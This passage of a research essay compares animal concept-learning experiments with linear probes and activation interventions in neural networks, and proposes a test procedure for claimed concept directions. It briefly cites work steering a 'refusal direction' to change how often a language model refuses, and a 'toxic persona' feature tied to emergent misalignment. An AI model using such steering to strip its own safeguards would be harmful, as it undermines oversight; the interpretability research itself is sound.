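An ordinary transfer test uses only the last column, so if a bird fails it, the experimenter can't tell whether the bird memorised displays or learned three separate if-then rules. Wright (1997), in *Concept Learning and Learning Strategies*, found no evidence of if-then rules. Birds that had to peck the sample more often relied less on whole displays and more on the relation, which explains the full transfer after 20 pecks that Colombo and Scarf describe. In a later experiment that also withheld half of the displays, pigeons did well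 on untrained displays but not on new pictures, which suggests that they had partly learned if-then rules. The number of pecks made no systematic difference in that experiment.

The same split would be useful for testing a probe meant to detect whether two words in a sentence are the same. A layer might have one activation that rises when "dog" occurs twice and another that rises when "cat" does. A probe that added these together would succeed on new sentences and on new arrangements of the training words but miss a repeated "zebra". That failure would be evidence only against the probe's direction, since the network might have another activation for a repeated "zebra". But if probes trained on one set of words always failed on the next set, the layer would seem to contain many separate rules and no general representation of sameness.

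### Inside and outside

Some relations cannot be judged from any small part of a picture. *Teaching pigeons an abstract relational rule* (Herrnstein, Vaughan and colleagues, 1989) tested whether pigeons could tell if a dot lay inside or outside a closed curve. Some curves had bays and bulges, so a dot with the curve on three sides could be either inside or outside.

Four pigeons trained with the same 80 slides for 49 sessions and learned almost nothing. The share of each bird's pecking that went to rewarded slides was between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 means no discrimination. The birds had not even memorised the slides, although pigeons can memorise 80 photographs of natural scenes within about a dozen sessions.

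When the pigeons did not at first learn "inside", the experimenters coloured the inside of the curves bright red. The birds soon learned to sort these slides. This did not initially help them with curves filled in a much darker red, but they learned those too. When the experimenters replaced the red with the black of the background, the birds sorted much less accurately, though still better than chance, and they improved gradually with further training. On 30 slides with new curves and new dot positions, the four birds scored 0.79, 0.80, 0.68 and 0.80, compared with more than 0.9 on familiar slides. All four had therefore learned something that carried over to new curves.

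On the ten new slides with the dot in a bay or a bulge, however, their scores were 0.54, 0.63, 0.49 and 0.46. Only one bird showed weak signs of using the relation when nearby parts of the curve were misleading. Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that control by an abstract relation is a matter of degree, and that researchers should ask under what conditions pigeons use insideness rather than whether they can.

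A probe for "inside" could get a high average score from slides on which local cues happen to give the right answer, so the researcher should report scores for bays and bulges separately. The initial failure suggests that a network may work out whether a dot is inside a curve only when its task depends on the answer. Before concluding that a model does not represent the relation, a researcher should also probe it while it is answering a question about what is inside what.

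### Matching one relation to another

In relational matching, an animal that sees two identical padlocks must choose two identical cups over a pencil and a shoe. If it sees two different objects instead, it must choose the pencil and the shoe.

Under some conditions, chimpanzees can match a pair of identical objects to another identical pair, and a pair of different objects to another different pair. Zentall and colleagues describe an experiment with three chimpanzees that had already learned to choose a heart shape after two identical objects and a diagonal shape after two different ones. They then matched pairs to pairs with 80 to 88% accuracy, without the shapes present and with food after every choice, right or wrong. Infant chimpanzees without this training failed, even though they could match single new objects on the first trial. One explanation is that the shapes make the task simpler.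 A chimpanzee that thinks of a heart when it sees two padlocks, and again when it sees two cups, only has to match a heart to a heart.

Learning labels is not always enough. Macaques learned to choose a circle after identical pairs and a triangle after different ones, and this transferred to new pairs, but they stayed at chance when they had to match pairs to pairs. In probing terms, the monkeys' responses showed that their brains distinguished the relations, but the monkeys did not use that distinction in the matching task. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues, 2011) cites gorillas and orangutans that succeeded without any symbol training, so labels are not always necessary either.

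Monkeys have more difficulty when each display has only two items. Baboons matched displays of 16 icons but fell to chance when the experimenters gradually reduced the number to two. Truppa and colleagues trained five capuchins on a large set of two-icon displays, and after 100 sessions of 96 trials all five were still correct only about 49% of the time. Under other training conditions, they eventually found relational matching in this species, including with new stimuli.

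In 2008 the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that even success on this task does not show that an animal compares relations. The animal could estimate how much the items in the sample vary and choose the alternative that varies about as much. That would require one number for each display and a comparison between two of them. The baboons' dependence on large displays fits this explanation well.

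One response is that variety is itself relational, because a single icon has none. Zentall and colleagues similarly argue that baboons and pigeons ignored what the icons looked like and matched displays by the relations among them. In 2015, Smirnova and colleagues reported that hooded crows trained only to match single displays by identity went on to match two-item displays by the relation between the items, without training on that task. This makes it less likely that the crows had slowly learned a rule about variety, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a pair of identical items still has less variety than a mismatched pair.

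Relations other than sameness provide a better test. A square above a circle and a circle above a square contain the same two items and have the same entropy, so estimating variety would not be enough for an animal to match by "above" and "below". Truppa and colleagues cite earlier work in which capuchins solved one matching task based on above and below and another based on relative size. A probe study that used several such relations would also be more convincing than one that used only sameness.

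Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, point out that neural networks learn "same" and "different" in a similar way to pigeons, crows and baboons. These animals generalise the two relations to new items, but their accuracy depends on how varied their training was, and they may need thousands of trials.

### Why a linear probe cannot compute sameness

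A probe can work out "larger" by subtracting one size from another. It cannot do anything similar for "same". Suppose a layer stores two items as a and b, each coded as +1 or −1. A linear probe gives the pair the score

s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c

where w₁, w₂ and c are constants. Adding the scores of the two "same" pairs gives

s(1, 1) + s(−1, −1) = 2c

and adding the scores of the two "different" pairs gives

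s(1, −1) + s(−1, 1) = 2c.

To classify all four pairs correctly, the probe would have to give both "same" pairs positive scores and both "different" pairs negative scores. Then 2c would be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

The proof works for longer codes too. If a layer stores the two items in separate lists of numbers, a linear score is always the sum of a part that depends on the first item, a part that depends on the second, and a constant. For any two items A and B, it follows that

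s(A, A) + s(B, B) = s(A, B) + s(B, A).

Within these four pairs, the AUROC for "same" is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights are. Accuracy is less reliable because, with the codes above, the score a − b + 1 misclassifies only the pair (1, −1). Accuracy can therefore reach 75% on new items without any representation of sameness. If the researcher shows each "different" pair in only one order, accuracy can be even higher, so the test set needs both orders.

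If a linear probe separates "same" from "different" for new items, with both orders included and an AUROC near 1, some earlier part of the network must have combined the two items nonlinearly. Sameness is therefore a stronger test than "larger", because the probe could not have made the comparison alone.

The nonlinear step can be simple. Many networks use units that output max(0, x), which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Two such units can compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a). Their sum is the distance between a and b, which is 0 if the items are the same and 2 if they are different. A linear probe can read that sum directly. Geiger and colleagues give a solution of this kind for longer lists, with two units for each number in the list. It works for any items, including ones the network has never seen.

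They also showed that a network can learn to do this. They trained a network with one hidden layer on pairs of random vectors and tested it on vectors absent from training. It needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect. The result depended crucially on how the items were coded. If each item has its own input that is 1 for that item and 0 for all others, the weights attached to a new item's input never change during training, so the network's response to that item is arbitrary.

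The proof requires only a nonlinear step, so the researcher still needs an untrained network as a control. A layer with random weights also combines the items nonlinearly, and, as with the random features discussed earlier, a linear probe may be able to recover sameness if the layer is wide enough. A probe on raw pixels can't replace this control, because the proof guarantees that it will do badly when the two objects don't overlap. In that case, its linear score is a sum of one part for each object.

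### Sameness in vision transformers

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) showed that how well a network tells same from different depends on its earlier training and on the pictures used. Stabinger and colleagues had argued in 2021 that relational concepts were harder for neural networks than other concepts. Tartaglini's team further trained a version of CLIP built as a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens, to say whether two objects were identical. The table gives its accuracy on four kinds of new objects, where guessing would give 50%.

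| Trained on | Closed curves | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed curves | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The network trained on plain curves transferred almost fully to everything else. The network trained on coloured shapes had a transfer index of 1 for photographs but 0 for curves. A researcher who had tested only photographs would have concluded that both networks had learned the same general concept.

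Colour and texture explain much of the difference. In the set of coloured shapes, two different objects always differed in colour, texture and shape, so a network could succeed by comparing colours. Tartaglini and colleagues tested this with pairs that matched in only some of these properties. When two objects had the same colour and texture but different shapes, the CLIP network trained on coloured shapes called 89% of the pairs "same". A network trained from scratch on coloured shapes called 86% of pairs that matched only in colour "same". These networks had learned to compare objects, but by the wrong property. A test of a relation therefore needs to vary cues independently, as a test of a category does.

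Tartaglini and colleagues also trained linear probes on CLIP's activations without training the network further. The probes were right on 80 to 100% of pairs of new objects, depending on the kind of picture. One possible reason is that CLIP learned from captions with phrases such as "two of". Measuring how much CLIP's training contributed would require fitting the same probes to an untrained copy. The study's randomly initialised networks do not provide this comparison, because the researchers then trained all their weights on the task.

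Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, looked inside such networks. In their relational matching task, each image showed two pairs of objects, and the network had to determine whether both pairs had the same relation. If we code each pair as +1 for "same" and −1 for "different", the answer is the product of the two codes. By the proof above, no linear probe can compute that product from the two codes, so the task needs a second nonlinear step after the network has classified each pair.

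The CLIP network's processing followed a matching order. In the early layers, patches mostly drew information from other patches of the same object. In the middle layers, they drew on the other object in the pair, and then on the other pair. Linear probes classified pairs as "same" or "different" almost perfectly from about the fifth layer onwards.

The researchers then added the probe's "different" direction to the network's activations for a pair of identical objects. When they did this at the fifth layer, the network reliably answered as if the objects differed. As a control, they added the direction that matched the pair's actual relation, which had little effect. In deeper layers the probes remained just as accurate, but the intervention stopped working. Probe accuracy alone would therefore not have shown that the network's answer depended on the probe's direction only around the fifth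 layer.

Lepori and colleagues also tested how abstract the comparison was. They found separate parts of the activations for an object's colour and shape, and replaced their contents with artificial values. If the network could compare any two values, it should have answered "same" whenever both objects received the same one. It did so most often when the new value was the sum of two real colours or shapes, less often when it was a blend of two, and not at all when it was random. The network had done more than memorise objects, but its comparison worked only for values that resembled real ones. Herrnstein's pigeons had similar trouble with curves that differed too much from those they knew.

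The network gives each pair a value for "same" or "different" and then compares the values, which is also close to what Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli described. Whether this counts as a "relation between relations" depends on how the term is defined. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that at one layer a direction for sameness tracked the relation across many colours and shapes and influenced the answer. This claim applies only to networks trained on this task and, among the types Lepori and colleagues tested, only to CLIP and DINOv2.

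### Relations in language models

Researchers have often studied relations in language models by putting examples in the prompt. If a prompt lists "hot, cold" and "big, small" and ends with "fast", the model will usually continue with "slow". In 2023 Todd and co-workers found they could capture such a task in a single vector, called a function vector. They averaged the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, over many prompts with the same relation. Adding the function vector for opposites to the activations for a new word, with no examples in the prompt, often made the model produce the word's opposite.

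Unlike most probes, a function vector comes with causal evidence. But it could represent either the relation "opposite" alone or the relation together with the format of the prompt. Researchers can find out which by changing the format, for instance by replacing the list of word pairs with multiple-choice questions about opposites.

In 2025 and 2026, Opiełka and co-workers tested whether function vectors represent a relation regardless of prompt format. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so a vector that steered the model successfully in one format did not represent the relation in general. The team then searched for attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation across formats. The vectors from these heads, which they called concept vectors, were more stable across formats and languages.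 Concept vectors generalised better than function vectors when the format changed, but steered the model less well when it stayed the same.

The 2025 study found stable concept vectors for verbal relations such as "opposite", but not for "previous" and "next", as in the step from one letter or number to its neighbour. Because the researchers selected the heads for their stability across particular formats, a fair test of a concept vector should also include a format that was not used in the selection.

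## Whether the members are treated as one class

A pigeon that pecks the same button for five views of a brick may have learned one thing about bricks or five separate things about five pictures. To find out which, an experimenter can change the correct response to one view and see what the bird does with the other four. If it applies the new response to them without further training, the views are functionally equivalent, meaning that what the bird learns about one carries over to the rest. According to *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*, by Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues, Herrnstein held that a true concept must show more of this carryover than the members' resemblance can explain.

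### Vaughan's reversals

In 1988 Vaughan divided 40 slides of trees arbitrarily into two sets of 20. His pigeons earned food by pecking at the slides in one set and nothing by pecking at the others. Once they had learned this, he switched which set earned food. He repeated the switch many times. Eventually the birds needed to see only a few slides after a switch before they responded correctly to the rest.

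A test with new items could not have shown this. All 40 slides showed trees, and the slides in a set had only their history in common, so the birds could not have told which set a new picture of a tree belonged to. When a bird switched its response to a slide it had not seen since the swap, it went against its last experience with that slide, so it must have relied on what had happened with other slides.

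Critics replied that the quick switching had appeared only after many swaps of the same slides, so the birds might have learned to reverse each response separately. For example, a bird could have memorised two lists of slides to peck and used the first few slides to tell which list applied. That would not work with slides that had never been through a swap. Hosokawa, Honda and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories during group reversal task*, therefore tested two macaques with new pictures. Half of the pictures in each set of eight predicted fruit juice and half predicted salt water. After more than 200 sessions with familiar sets, the monkeys had learned to switch after one unavoidable error on the first trial following a swap, and they usually got the other seven pictures right.

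The monkeys did nearly as well with sets they had first seen that day. After the first swap, one monkey took an average of 2.4 blocks of eight trials to complete a block without errors, and the other took 2.0. Two is the minimum, because the first block always contains an error. Larger sets of up to 20 pictures took longer to learn, but the monkeys' performance just after a swap did not reliably change with set size.

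Hosokawa and colleagues also varied when the swap came. When it came immediately after the first perfect block, the two monkeys needed 3.8 and 4.3 blocks to recover. When they had four more blocks of practice first, both needed 2.0. So the monkeys could sort all eight pictures correctly before they could quickly switch them together. Hosokawa and colleagues conclude that the category forms during the extra blocks, although the monkeys' memories of the individual pictures may also have been less secure at first.

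Another explanation fits both the pigeon and monkey results without requiring classes. An animal could remember each picture's outcome separately and follow the rule "after a surprise, do the opposite for everything". An experimenter could rule this out by using four sets and swapping only two of them, since an animal that followed the rule would wrongly switch its responses to the other two as well.

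### Teaching a new response

Training a new response avoids this problem because there is nothing to reverse. *Associative concept learning in animals* describes a 1992 experiment in which pigeons learned to peck one key for cars and people and another for chairs and flowers. They then learned to peck two new keys, one for cars and one for flowers. When tested on all four kinds of picture with the new keys, the birds chose correctly 87% of the time for the retrained kinds and 72% for people and chairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the transfer index is (72 − 50) / (87 − 50), or about 0.59. People look no more like cars than like flowers, so the birds had probably linked them to cars through the shared response.

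The paper's explanation is that the birds had come to represent the linked stimuli in the same way. In the experiment with coloured lights and lines, a pigeon might have coded the vertical line as "red". Some evidence comes from a study that reversed the correct responses to only some of the samples. The birds relearned the lines more slowly when only the lines were reversed than when both the lines and the colours were, although reversing both was twice as large a change. Reversing only the colours caused no such delay. This makes sense if the birds had coded lines as colours, because they would then have needed a new code for the lines only when the lines and colours no longer shared a correct response.

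The results are less consistent when the experimenter teaches a new response to only a few members. In one experiment, pigeons sorted 48 pictures, learned new responses to four of them, and mostly kept the old responses for the other 44. The pigeons may not have formed a class, or they may have had no way of knowing that the change applied to the other pictures. Jitsumori and colleagues partly succeeded with patterns of lights in two arbitrary sets. They changed the rewards for some patterns and tested others without food. They did this once with each set as the rewarded one, so a bird that only repeated what it had last learned would average 50%. Two of the four pigeons linked patterns whose rewards had never changed together in training, but each made only one of the two possible links.

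A study of pigeons and people used views of objects, which are easier to group. Four pigeons learned to peck one of four buttons for each of four simple solid shapes, such as a brick and an arch, shown from five angles. The experimenters then changed which button was correct for one view of each shape and did not show the other views until the test. In a second experiment, three other pigeons learned the new responses on a separate set of buttons while still practising the old responses. This removed any conflict between the old and new buttons and made forgetting unlikely.

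The table compares these birds with pigeons that had learned only one view of each shape, and with 18 students who did the first experiment by trial and error. Chance accuracy is 25%.

| Group | Trained or retrained view (%) | Other views (%) | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons, same buttons | 82 | 35 | 0.18 |
| Pigeons, new buttons | 94 | 47 | 0.32 |
| Pigeons that had learned only one view | 95 | 50 | 0.36 |
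| Students | 92 | 92 | 1.00 |

The pigeons in the third row had never seen the other views, so their index measures how far a response spreads through resemblance alone. The birds that had learned to give all five views the same response did no better than these pigeons. A third experiment, in which the birds responded to the shapes with different numbers of pecks instead of different buttons, gave the same result.

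The students' success shows that the procedure can detect a class, though naming the shapes may have helped them. The pigeons could also have failed because they had difficulty with changed rules. Many experiments in which pigeons passed such tests had included repeated reversals, which may have taught the birds that the members change together.

Transfer to new items can therefore occur without treatment as one class, and vice versa. Vaughan's pigeons treated slides as a class even though the slides shared no feature that would allow transfer to new ones. The pigeons trained on shapes did transfer their training to new views, but when they later learned something new about one view, they did not apply it to the others.

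### Removing and adding a direction

Pigeon researchers can only infer the shared code that carries a new response from one member to another. In a network, researchers can change the activations and observe the effect. To remove a concept direction w, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

For example, if w = (2, 1) and h = (3, 3), then w·h = 9 and w·w = 5, so h′ = (3, 3) − 1.8 × (2, 1) = (−0.6, 1.2) and w·h′ = 0. After removal, every input has the same position along w, so the probe gives the same output for all of them.

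The opposite intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known case, in which the direction is the difference of means between prompts that a language model refuses and prompts that it answers. Interventions along this direction can strongly change how often the model refuses.

Removing one direction may leave the same information available along another. In 2021 Elazar and co-workers addressed this with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations, removed the classifier's direction, and repeated this on what remained until the property was no longer linearly decodable. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words, and compared this with the effect of removing random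 directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports a similar separation in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The researchers traced which internal features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. They then switched off different groups of features, rather than removing the probe's direction.

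| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next tokens changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0 |
| Those that contributed only to the probe | 41.3 | 0 |
| Those that contributed only to the next token | 101.8 | 100 |
| Those that contributed to both | 36.5 | 38 |

The second row shows that a large drop in the probe's score need not affect what the model writes next. The procedure partly guarantees this result, because the researchers chose features that their tracing had not linked to the next token. Even so, switching off the probe-only features for a truthfulness probe changed 25% of next tokens. The prompts also matter. A model continuing a report about harassment may not need to judge toxicity to choose the next word, but it would if asked whether the quoted message was offensive.

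### Whether interventions make the animal tests unnecessary

Interventions provide direct evidence about the network, whereas a probe's score depends partly on the probe itself. If adding a direction makes a network answer "cat" and removing it stops that answer, one might conclude that the network has the concept and that tests with carpets, near misses and unfamiliar stimuli would add nothing.

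Network A, from the earlier example, shows why they are still needed. Its first activation detects cats and determines its answer, with a threshold of 0.5. Its second activation detects carpets. The table shows what happens when a researcher intervenes along w = (1, 3), the direction of the probe that failed on new pictures.

| Picture | Activations | Answer | With w removed | Answer | With w added | Answer |
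|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on carpet | (1, 3) | Cat | (0, 0) | No cat | (2, 6) | Cat |
| Empty lawn | (0, 0) | No cat | (0, 0) | No cat | (1, 3) | Cat |
| Cat on lawn | (1, 0) | Cat | (0.9, −0.3) | Cat | (2, 3) | Cat |
| Empty carpet | (0, 3) | No cat | (−0.9, 0.3) | No cat | (1, 6) | Cat |

Both interventions work perfectly on the two kinds of picture used to train the probe. Removing w makes the network fail to detect the cat on the carpet, and adding w makes it report a cat on an empty lawn. Yet the probe's score mostly tracks carpets. Adding w raises the score by 10, of which 9 comes from the carpet activation, but only the small cat component affects the network's answer. Even the direction (0.1, 3) would produce the answer "cat" if added at six times its length. Successful steering therefore shows that something in the direction influences the answer, but not that the direction's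 score follows the concept. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that steering can change several features at once or work through unintended pathways.

The third row reveals the problem, because the network still recognises the cat on the lawn after the researcher removes w. Interventions need well-chosen pictures as much as probes do, since a researcher would find this problem only by thinking to test cats on lawns, as in the crossed design from the animal experiments.

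Interventions would be even more misleading in a network that itself answered "cat" whenever it detected a carpet, because removing or adding a carpet direction would control its answers on every picture. Wilson's experiment with oleic acid was an intervention of this kind. It showed that the ants used the smell, but not that they had a concept of death.

### Concepts that the task does not use

A direction can also track a concept perfectly even when the network does not use it for the task. Theodoridis and colleagues found cases in which a small vision-language model gave the wrong answer to a simple question about a street scene, even though a linear probe could read the right answer from its activations. They call this a cognitive failure, as opposed to a perceptual failure, in which the information is not linearly encoded. The macaques that could label pairs but not match them showed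 a similar gap.

If removing a direction has no effect, the researcher should conclude only that the network does not depend on that direction for this task at this layer. The network might have the same information elsewhere, as amnesic probing assumes, or it might have finished using the information by that layer. Vision transformers that judged sameness, for example, had apparently finished using it after the fifth layer.

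The evidence a developer needs depends on the claim. A probe meant to flag toxic text needs a direction that tracks toxicity, and it can work even if the model doesn't use that direction when it writes. Saying that the model treats toxic messages as a class is a claim about what the model does with them, so the developer needs evidence that the model uses a common representation.

### A network version of Vaughan's test

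Vaughan's test and an intervention could supply this evidence together. The following design uses the number three, but it would work for other concepts.

1. Find a direction that separates threes from twos across digits, dots, fingers and spheres, and fix it before any further training.
2. Teach a vision-language model to answer "dax" to threes and "wug" to twos, using only digits and dots. The researcher can do this by further training or by putting examples in the prompt.
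3. Test the model on fingers and spheres without telling it whether its answers are right.
4. Repeat the test on fingers and spheres with the fixed direction removed, and again with a random direction removed.

Suppose the model answers "dax" to 90% of the threes and 10% of the twos among digits and dots, a difference of 80 points. Among fingers and spheres, the untaught half, it answers "dax" to 80% of the threes and 10% of the twos, a difference of 70. The index of spread to the untaught half is then 70/80, or about 0.88. If removing the direction changes the untaught half's figures to 47% and 43%, the difference shrinks to 4 points, and the direction accounts for 1 − 4/70, or about 94%, of the correct sorting there. Removing a random direction should leave the difference near 70. The researcher should compare differences rather than the number of "dax" answers, because removal might make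 the model answer "dax" more often to both twos and threes and still destroy the distinction between them.

| New response spreads to the untaught half | Removing the direction abolishes it there | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network treats the members as a class and depends on this direction to do so |
| Yes | No | The network treats them as a class by some other route |
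| No | Not applicable | The new response depends on something specific to digits and dots |

The last row would not prove that the network lacks the class. Like the pigeons that learned new responses to four pictures out of 48, a model might reasonably apply the new word only to the kinds of picture it was taught with.

The first row needs controls too. A response can spread through resemblance, as it did in the pigeons that had learned a single view, so the untaught half should look as unlike the taught half as possible. The researcher should repeat the experiment with "dax" and "wug" exchanged, as Jitsumori and colleagues did with rewards, in case the model is already more likely to produce one word for certain pictures. A pseudo-category that mixes twos and threes at random provides a baseline, since a response taught to half of it should not spread to the other half. Further training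 could move the representation away from the fixed direction, which would make removing that direction look ineffective. Teaching through the prompt reduces this risk because it leaves the network's weights unchanged, but a long prompt can still shift the activations.

A closer copy of Vaughan's experiment would remove any resemblance between members of a set. A researcher could divide nonsense words at random into four sets, teach a language model a response to each set, and repeatedly swap the responses to two of them. After each swap, the researcher would count how many words the model had to see before it answered correctly for the rest of those two sets without changing its answers for the other two. The researcher would then remove the direction that separates the swapped sets and see whether the model went back to relearning the words one at a time. A probe's accuracy would be weak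 evidence here because a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, whereas the switching would be the model's own behaviour.

None of the probe studies described so far carried out this whole test. Zeng and Wang's experiment with nonsense words came closest, because their language models sometimes switched after a single mistake. However, their task, adapted from one Bernardi used with monkeys, kept returning to the same two sets of rules. The models could therefore have switched quickly by memorising two lists, which is how Vaughan's critics suggested his results could be explained. New words and partial swaps would test that explanation, and removing the direction would show whether the switching depended on it.

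## A test procedure for a claimed concept direction

Researchers have already adapted ideas about concepts in animals and people into tests for AI systems. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew five principles from research on animal cognition:

- Design control conditions as if trying to prove your own explanation wrong.
- Vary the stimuli.
- Look at what kinds of mistakes the subject makes, as well as how many.
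- Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
- Adapt the task to the subject, so that a failure does not just reflect an unsuitable test.

*Position* applies the principles to transitive inference, which means concluding from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" that A is bigger than C. The table gives the accuracy it reports for GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

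| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A short chain of letters | 1.00 |
| Animals in order of size | 0.97 |
| Random strings | 0.92 |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 0.78 |
| Unrelated words, learned from feedback | 0.40 |

The reversed animals work like a crossed cue, because the model had to override what it had learned about the animals and follow the order in the prompt. In the last task, the prompt stated no order. The model saw two words at a time, chose one, and got feedback on whether it was right. The pairs were neighbours in a hidden order of seven words, and the model mastered them within three to five trials. But it performed at chance on pairs that were not neighbours, such as the second and sixth words. Both of those words had been right in one training pair and wrong in another, so the model could not succeed by picking the word that had been right more often.

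These tests assess a whole model's answers, so they would not show what any direction in the activations tracks. A model could fail the last task even if one of its layers had a good direction for "larger".

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, came closer to testing probes, although they started from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts rather than from animal research. They generated images in 18 classes with invented names, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of outline. They ran the images through five image networks and trained linear classifiers on the output to predict both the class names and these three components.

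| Test | What the network has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Change the predicted name when a defining feature changes | About 98% correct |
| Token of type | Let a probe for a component, such as "horizontal", work on classes absent from its training | About 75% after training on one class per component, higher after training on many |
| Modular | Keep the other components intact when researchers remove one | Largely passed |
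| Causal | Lose the ability to tell classes apart by a component when researchers remove it | Every network failed |

The first result depended on the training data. When each class had its own colour in 99% of the training images, the pretrained networks' accuracy on images that broke the link between class and colour fell to about 75%, still far above the 5.6% expected from guessing.

The failures on the causal test are hard to interpret. Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each component, so the same information may have survived elsewhere. Removing more directions damaged all the components. In the pretrained networks, a classifier that the researchers had added did the naming, so a pass would have shown only that one probe depended on the same direction as another, not that the network itself used the concept.

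They also omit several tests that matter for probes. The "token of type" test holds out new combinations of familiar components, but the same program drew all the images, so none came from an unfamiliar regime. Every image belonged to one of the 18 classes, so there were no near misses. Because the components add up, no test could check who does what to whom.

### The procedure

None of the studies described so far applies all the animal tests to a single concept direction. The following procedure is a new proposal that combines those tests with the controls that probe researchers already use.

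| Step | Data needed | Statistic | Result that defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and its rivals | A written definition, a list of rival explanations, and a choice of layer, token and threshold | None | A rival predicts the same result on every planned test |
| 2. Run controls | Random labels for whatever recurs, an untrained copy of the network, and the raw input | Difference in AUROC between the probe and each control | A control does about as well as the probe |
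| 3. Cross cues with the category | Equal numbers of all four combinations, for each cue on the list | Category effect and cue effect | The cue effect is at least as large as the category effect |
| 4. Hold out regimes | Several kinds of material absent from training | Transfer index for each regime | An index near 0 in a regime that the claim covers |
| 5. Test the boundary | Near misses, and a graded series that people have rated | AUROC against near misses alone, and correlation with ratings of borderline items | AUROC near 0.5, or no correlation where people agree with one another |
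| 6. Swap roles, if the concept has them | Pairs with the same content and opposite roles | Share of pairs that the probe ranks correctly | A share near 50% |
| 7. Intervene | A task that requires the concept, plus random and rival directions | Change in how well the model's answers separate examples from non-examples | No more change than a random direction causes |

Failures at different steps can count against different claims. A tie with the untrained network in step 2 counts only against claims about what training produced. A failure in step 7 counts only against the claim that the model uses the direction for that task.

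Researchers often find it hard to think of rivals to their own explanation. Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, describes an example from infant research. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it back down. Almost all of them then reached for the helper. The experimenters had tested several simpler explanations, but in 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the scene with the helper. When the climber bounced in both scenes, infants showed no preference. Researchers should therefore ask a sceptical colleague to add to their list of rival explanations.

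Writing the claim down first also matters because researchers often name a feature after looking at what activates it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a feature in an OpenAI model that responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers called it a "toxic persona" and concluded that it represents a kind of character rather than a trait. This reading is plausible, and a crossed design could test it by measuring the feature's response to toxic remarks by an ordinary narrator and polite remarks by a villain.

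### An invented probe for threats

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on one layer of a language model, using English emails, half of which contain threats. On held-out emails the probe has an AUROC of 0.94, and the researcher wants to call its direction "the threat direction". (All the scores for this probe are invented.)

The researcher defines a threat as a message in which the writer says they will harm the reader or the reader's property, such as "I'm going to break your windows." The rival explanations are that the direction tracks violent vocabulary, an angry tone, or any message about imminent harm.

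Some people wrote emails in both the training set and the held-out set, so the probe might have memorised which senders make threats. To check this, the researcher gives each sender a random label and trains a control probe to predict it, which reaches an AUROC of 0.60 on held-out emails. A probe on an untrained copy of the network reaches 0.71, and a classifier that only counts words reaches 0.83. The original probe beats all three, but judging by the word-count result, vocabulary alone could produce much of its score. The same concern applies to published probes. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports perfect separation of pain from pleasure in the first layers of a language model, where little processing has happened, and includes a word-count classifier to test whether the words alone are enough to separate them.

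Next, the researcher crosses threats with violent words. The probe labels these percentages of messages as threats:

| | Violent words | No violent words |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 94 | 62 |
| No threat | 34 | 6 |

"Pay by Friday or your shop won't open on Monday" is a threat with no violent words, while "The storm smashed our windows" uses a violent word but isn't a threat. The category effect (threat or not) is 58 points and the cue effect (violent words or not) is 30, so the direction's score depends on more than vocabulary, though violent words also raise it.

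Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains why a high AUROC cannot reveal that a score mixes the claimed concept with another feature. Suppose a score adds 1 for a threat and 0.5 for violent words. Threats then score 1 or 1.5, and other messages score 0 or 0.5. The AUROC is 1, even though violent words raise the score of every message that contains them.

Klein also measured how much this matters in practice, using probes for whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews in which people had rewritten only the remarks about food. For one model, among the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, these edits moved the "service" score by 54 to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Replacing neutral words with synonyms moved the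 scores very little. The food edits had a much smaller effect when opinions of food and service were unrelated in the training data.

A researcher who cannot collect balanced training data can still choose between probes by comparing them on conflicting cases alone, such as good service with bad food, as Klein did. For the same model, choosing the probe with the highest AUROC on these cases reduced the average shift from 69% to 54% and lowered ordinary AUROC by only 0.012. However, conflicting cases are not enough to validate a probe, because a probe that gave higher scores when the food was bad would also do perfectly on them.

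### Other languages and genres

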